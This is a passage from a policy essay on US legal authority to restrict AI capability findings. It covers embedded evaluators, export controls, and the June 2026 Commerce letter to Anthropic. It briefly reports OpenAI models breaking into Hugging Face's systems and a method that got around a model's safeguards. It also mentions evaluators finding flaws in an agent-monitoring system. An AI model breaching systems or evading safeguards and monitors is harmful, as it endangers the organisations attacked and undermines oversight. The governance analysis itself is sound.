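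One answer is to let vetted outsiders see the material. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

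Under the proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would tell readers whether the missing passages affected the conclusions. A similar statement could accompany any capability result that is partly controlled, so that readers would know whether they were missing a few technical details or the main reason to believe the result.

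Access like this has limits. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, they could not query the model involved. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how telling evaluators more about a company's internal tests helps them check its safety claims but raises the risk of a leak. Vetting also favours established organisations, so a doctoral student with a good idea is unlikely to get this kind of access. Some safety research requires the model weights themselves.

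Publishing more at the general level would help people outside the controlled tier. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues that software makers should publish the list of threats they have planned for, without the sensitive details. Attackers might notice a threat the maker had missed, but so might someone willing to report it. An AI developer could likewise publish the steps it thinks lead to a red line and keep back the methods. Outsiders could then point out a step the developer missed or a way around one it listed. Such oversights could lead an official to choose the wrong tier.

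Defenders have a stronger complaint, because they sometimes need the same tools as attackers. During the OpenAI incident, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated and thinks developers should not openly release dangerous capabilities at all. The incident shows that a defender under attack may need a capable model immediately, without first applying for permission, though one incident cannot settle the argument.

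The autumn of 2026 also showed how much work disclosure can create. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities became public in October, the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought this looked like the system working, with more people and money going into repairing software. A tier scheme could spread out such work by telling a program's maintainers about a weakness before everyone else. This is feasible when a program has a few dozen maintainers, but not when thousands of hospitals and water companies must deal with the weakness themselves, because a secret that so many people know will not last. The warning to these organizations has to be public and include instructions on what to do.

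## Legal authority over privately produced results

Suppose the developer that tested its model on 40 simulated power networks refuses to treat its method as controlled and plans to publish it next week. Congress has not written a law for this situation, so the government would have to use powers it holds for other purposes.

| Power | What it could restrict in this example | What it would miss |
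|---|---|---|
| Classification order | Results of tests that the government ran or paid for | The developer's own tests |
| Controlled unclassified information | An agency's copy, if another law protects the contents | The developer's copy, unless a contract covers it |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nothing, because the subject is not nuclear | Everything |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The method, if the developer applies for a patent on it | Everything else |
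| Export controls | Giving foreigners the weights, and perhaps the method or outputs | Sharing among Americans, and anything already public |
| Contracts and clearances | Whatever the developer or its staff agreed to protect | Anyone who made no such agreement |

### Classification and controlled unclassified information

The executive order on classification is still in force, and ISOO (2026) issued a notice about appeals under it on 17 August. The order's subjects are broad enough to include most worrying AI results. One is cryptology, so the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 would qualify by subject. But the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and the companies found these weaknesses while testing their own models.

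Obama's order has somewhat more authority over companies that depend on the government. Contractors, licensees and grantees must send findings to the relevant agency, but only if they believe the findings need classifying, and the agency can classify only information that meets the order's other conditions. A grant for hospital software would not bring the recipient's private hacking tests under the order.

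Officials can classify the findings of CAISI's evaluators, who work for the government. They could probably also classify an internal government report about a company's result, but that would not stop the company from publishing the result.

The rules on controlled unclassified information have a similar gap. An agency could withhold a company's report if another law protects its contents, for example as trade secrets, but it would need a contract to bind the company itself.

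### Nuclear law and patent secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act gives the government the most authority over private work, but only on nuclear subjects. If the developer had found that its model could solve a critical step in producing plutonium, the Secretary of Energy could classify the finding. A method for attacking power networks is outside the Act, however dangerous it is. The Act's weaker category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), would not cover the method either, since it applies only to government information.

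The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order patent applicants in any field of technology to keep an invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. An order normally lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Officials used this power on Keith Brueckner's laser fusion work and George Davida's encryption device. The idea is older than nuclear secrecy. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher's *Governing AI R&D* mentions a 1917 law that let the patent commissioner keep some private inventions secret.

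A developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent and instead using its method privately as a trade secret or publishing it. The Act also does not cover a score, or the fact that a model can do something, because neither is an invention.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had safeguards for general release, while Mythos lacked some of them and was available to fewer customers. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched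 off both models for everyone.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The dispute began with a test result from another company, reportedly Amazon, which had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. The defence website War on the Rocks blamed the episode on the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging such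 claims.

Commerce restricted the model but not the finding. That same day, Anthropic publicly described roughly how the technique worked: a user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. If the method was as dangerous as Sacks believed, the restriction left dangerous information public.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

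### Does using a model count as an export?

The Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that a transaction needs a licence. These letters take effect without public comment, and the department had often used them to block sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of its letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

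Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions the letter relied on. One permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The ban also covered Canadians, so the second provision is a strange basis for it.

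It is also doubtful that a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

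Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible response from Commerce, that access might amount to a slow transfer of the model because a foreign rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the regulations do not treat giving object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like the source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

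For capability results, export law's definition of "technology" matters more than the question of access. The definition includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it arguably covers a model's outputs if they would enable a cyberattack. Another article in Just Security gives code for missile guidance and plans for a radar component as examples. By the same reasoning, the developer might need a licence to show a foreign colleague its method or records of successful attacks.

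Export law would be much harder to apply to a bare score, because nobody needs the score to build anything. It also exempts material that is already widely available and does not stop Americans from sharing information with each other.

### Contracts, clearances and compulsory reports

A company can agree by contract to protect almost anything, including a bare fact that no official could classify. This makes contracts the most flexible of the existing powers, but also easy to misuse. According to *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (Wakeman, 2026), President Trump ordered federal contractors in November 2026 to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. Similar terms for AI test results could hide them from the legislators who would have to decide whether a tier scheme was working.

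The government has little contractual leverage over a company that doesn't have or want government contracts. Trump had ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, so by June officials had little ability to pressure the company by threatening to cancel its contracts.

A security clearance binds only the person who holds it. That person may have to submit writing for review before publication, and Executive Order 13526's procedure for challenging classification does not cover documents under that review. A colleague who makes the same discovery without holding a clearance is free to publish it.

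The government may be able to require companies to report results even if it cannot keep those results secret. The Defense Production Act lets the President collect information from companies, and President Biden relied on it in an AI order that is no longer in force. Mark and Scher think the Act could support reporting rules but not restrictions on publishing research, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence.

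### What Congress would have to authorize

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has authority to classify AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine against a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a court would almost certainly treat control over AI research as a major question.

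Congress would have to state plainly that an agency may restrict findings that private companies produce, though it would not have to list every measure in the statute. The Atomic Energy Act is a poor model on this point because lawyers argued for decades about whether its phrase "all data" includes private work. An agency that relied on a similar phrase today would probably lose in court.

### Which parts of a result are speech?

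Even if Congress clearly granted this authority, the law might still violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher's main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a man who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated source code, which people read and discuss, as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts.

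From this and later cases, Mark and Scher predict that:

- weights are probably not protected, because they instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas;
- algorithms for training and running models probably are, because engineers write them, read them and discuss them; and
- outputs probably are too, as the speech of the person using the model and not of the model itself.

A written test result resembles a scientific paper. It is one person telling others a fact, so courts would probably protect it as speech at least as strongly as an algorithm, although they might protect a company's research less than a university's.

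The law would therefore be weakest at suppressing the bare fact that a model can do something, which a sensible scheme would usually leave public anyway. Officials could restrict weights fairly easily, and this matters more because anyone who has the weights has the capability. The method is the difficult case, because it is dangerous but consists of ideas that people can explain in words.

### Prior restraint

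An order that stops people from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret Defense Department study. A classification label becomes a prior restraint only when the government enforces it, and Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this test in that situation.

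Early capability results are unlikely to meet the legal standard for stopping publication, because a precursor is by definition some steps away from harm. Even the encryption findings of 2026 would be a hard case, because the NSA said they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The judge in the *Progressive* case did stop a magazine from publishing, but nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government had no comparable evidence about AI.

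Courts are more tolerant of licensing systems, in which a person must apply before acting. Courts may uphold such a system if it sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, gives applicants access to a judge and makes the government justify each refusal. Mark and Scher think a system of this kind for model releases would probably be lawful.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching conflict resolution to terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that an attack on the United States was imminent. This precedent is more promising for early results than a rule that requires imminent danger, because it lets the government act on a future danger. But the group in *Holder* wanted to work directly with organisations that the government had named as terrorist, whereas a developer that publishes a method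 addresses everyone.

Congress might write the law as a duty to submit certain methods for review, and allow publication if the agency did not object within 30 days. That would look more like a licence than a ban, but a court could still apply the stricter test for bans whenever the agency objected.

### Procedures fast enough for AI

Under the normal process, an important federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and up to 90 more days in a second review. Those steps could take seven or eight months, not counting drafting the rule and answering the comments. Open-weight models can catch up with the best closed ones in less time.

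Questionnaires can take even longer. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The steps that Mark and Scher list take 208 days before a final review, which can last another 60. An agency that questioned only a few leading developers might avoid this, but otherwise each new set of safety tests could require another approval.

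Congress can exempt an agency from all of these procedures, and Mark and Scher think it should. Rules about military or foreign affairs are already exempt from public comment, and an agency can skip public comment on other rules for "good cause". A court accepted that reason for a 2003 rule on withdrawing licences from pilots who were security risks, although the rule came more than a year after the September 2001 attacks that prompted it.

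The nuclear system avoids much of the delay by setting general criteria in regulations, which an official then applies to one finding at a time without writing a new rule. An AI statute could allow the same approach. The official would still need good reasons, because a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

### Which nuclear safeguards might help

Four features of the nuclear rules could make an AI statute easier to defend.

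Restricted Data covers "all data" on only three subjects. An AI statute would need a subject narrower than "dangerous capabilities", such as methods that let a model break encryption now in use. Researchers could then tell whether the law applied to them, and the government could argue that it had restricted no more speech than necessary. But most precursors to dangerous capabilities would fall outside the law. For example, a model's ability to recover from a failed attempt contributes to cyberattacks, but a statute that named this ability would cover a large part of AI research.

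Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private nuclear information, and the decision must be in writing. A similar rule for AI would make one senior official accountable and give judges written reasons to review. The rule works for nuclear research because officials almost never need to use it. If AI companies reported dozens of sensitive methods a year, junior officials might have to impose short holds and refer only the longer restrictions to the senior official.

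The Department of Energy must announce each time it classifies privately produced information, though it can leave out the details. The public learned of the June 2026 letter only because Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. Requiring similar notices for AI would let Congress see how often officials used the power and whether they kept using it on the same company.

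Nuclear rules let people with access dispute a classification, but the Department of Energy's own classification office hears the appeal. A separate panel hears appeals over ordinary national security information, and agencies must follow its decisions in later cases. That process is far too slow for AI, where a dispute over a method that stays sensitive for nine months needs a ruling within weeks. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, someone who asks an agency to declassify information may wait a year before they can appeal if the agency doesn't respond, and the panel can then send the case back for another year.

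A court hearing can reveal the secret, as the *Progressive* lawsuit did. Mark and Scher note that the government often handles leaks through workplace discipline rather than prosecution because a trial might expose more. The statute would therefore need closed hearings and lawyers with security clearances for the developer. It would also have to put the burden of proof on the government, because a right to complain to an agency does not do so.

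Nobody knows whether these safeguards would be enough. The Supreme Court has never ruled on born secrecy, on whether software is speech or on the outputs of language models. The *Progressive* case ended before the appeals court could rule on it, and DOE adopted its present limits on classifying private information nearly twenty years later. The owners of SILEX, the only publicly announced case under those limits, did not object, so no private researcher has yet challenged the nuclear rules in court. Even if a court upheld the rules, it might rely on the special danger of nuclear weapons, and its decision would then do little to support a law about AI.

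### Civil liberties and national security

Officials can easily abuse a power to suppress findings, because the people who might object cannot see the suppressed findings. The June letter gave critics reason to worry, although it restricted a product rather than a finding. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already broken with Anthropic, celebrated the decision. Without a published standard, outsiders could not rule out that Commerce acted out of hostility, though this evidence does not prove that it did.

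Secrecy would also have made the dispute harder to resolve. The two sides disagreed about whether ordinary public models could find the same flaws, a question other experts could test. If Commerce had been able to classify the technique, Anthropic could not have explained publicly why it thought the danger was small.

National security officials argue that nobody can take back a method once it is public, so punishing the publisher afterwards achieves little. Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian-language article *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the strongest models to digital nuclear weapons. A company also has a commercial motive to play down a fault in its own product. Sacks described the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused to act. The Commerce Department could impose it in an afternoon.

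These are good reasons for a power to delay publication briefly while independent experts check a claim. They are much weaker reasons for indefinite secrecy, especially when foreign developers may soon make the same discovery. Antipov doubts that restricting American models improves security much when Chinese developers are releasing models such as GLM-5.2.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards if officials are going to allow and block models. But both are discussing the release of models. Blocking a product raises fewer free-speech problems than suppressing a report about it, so Congress could well pass a law on deployment that doesn't cover test results.
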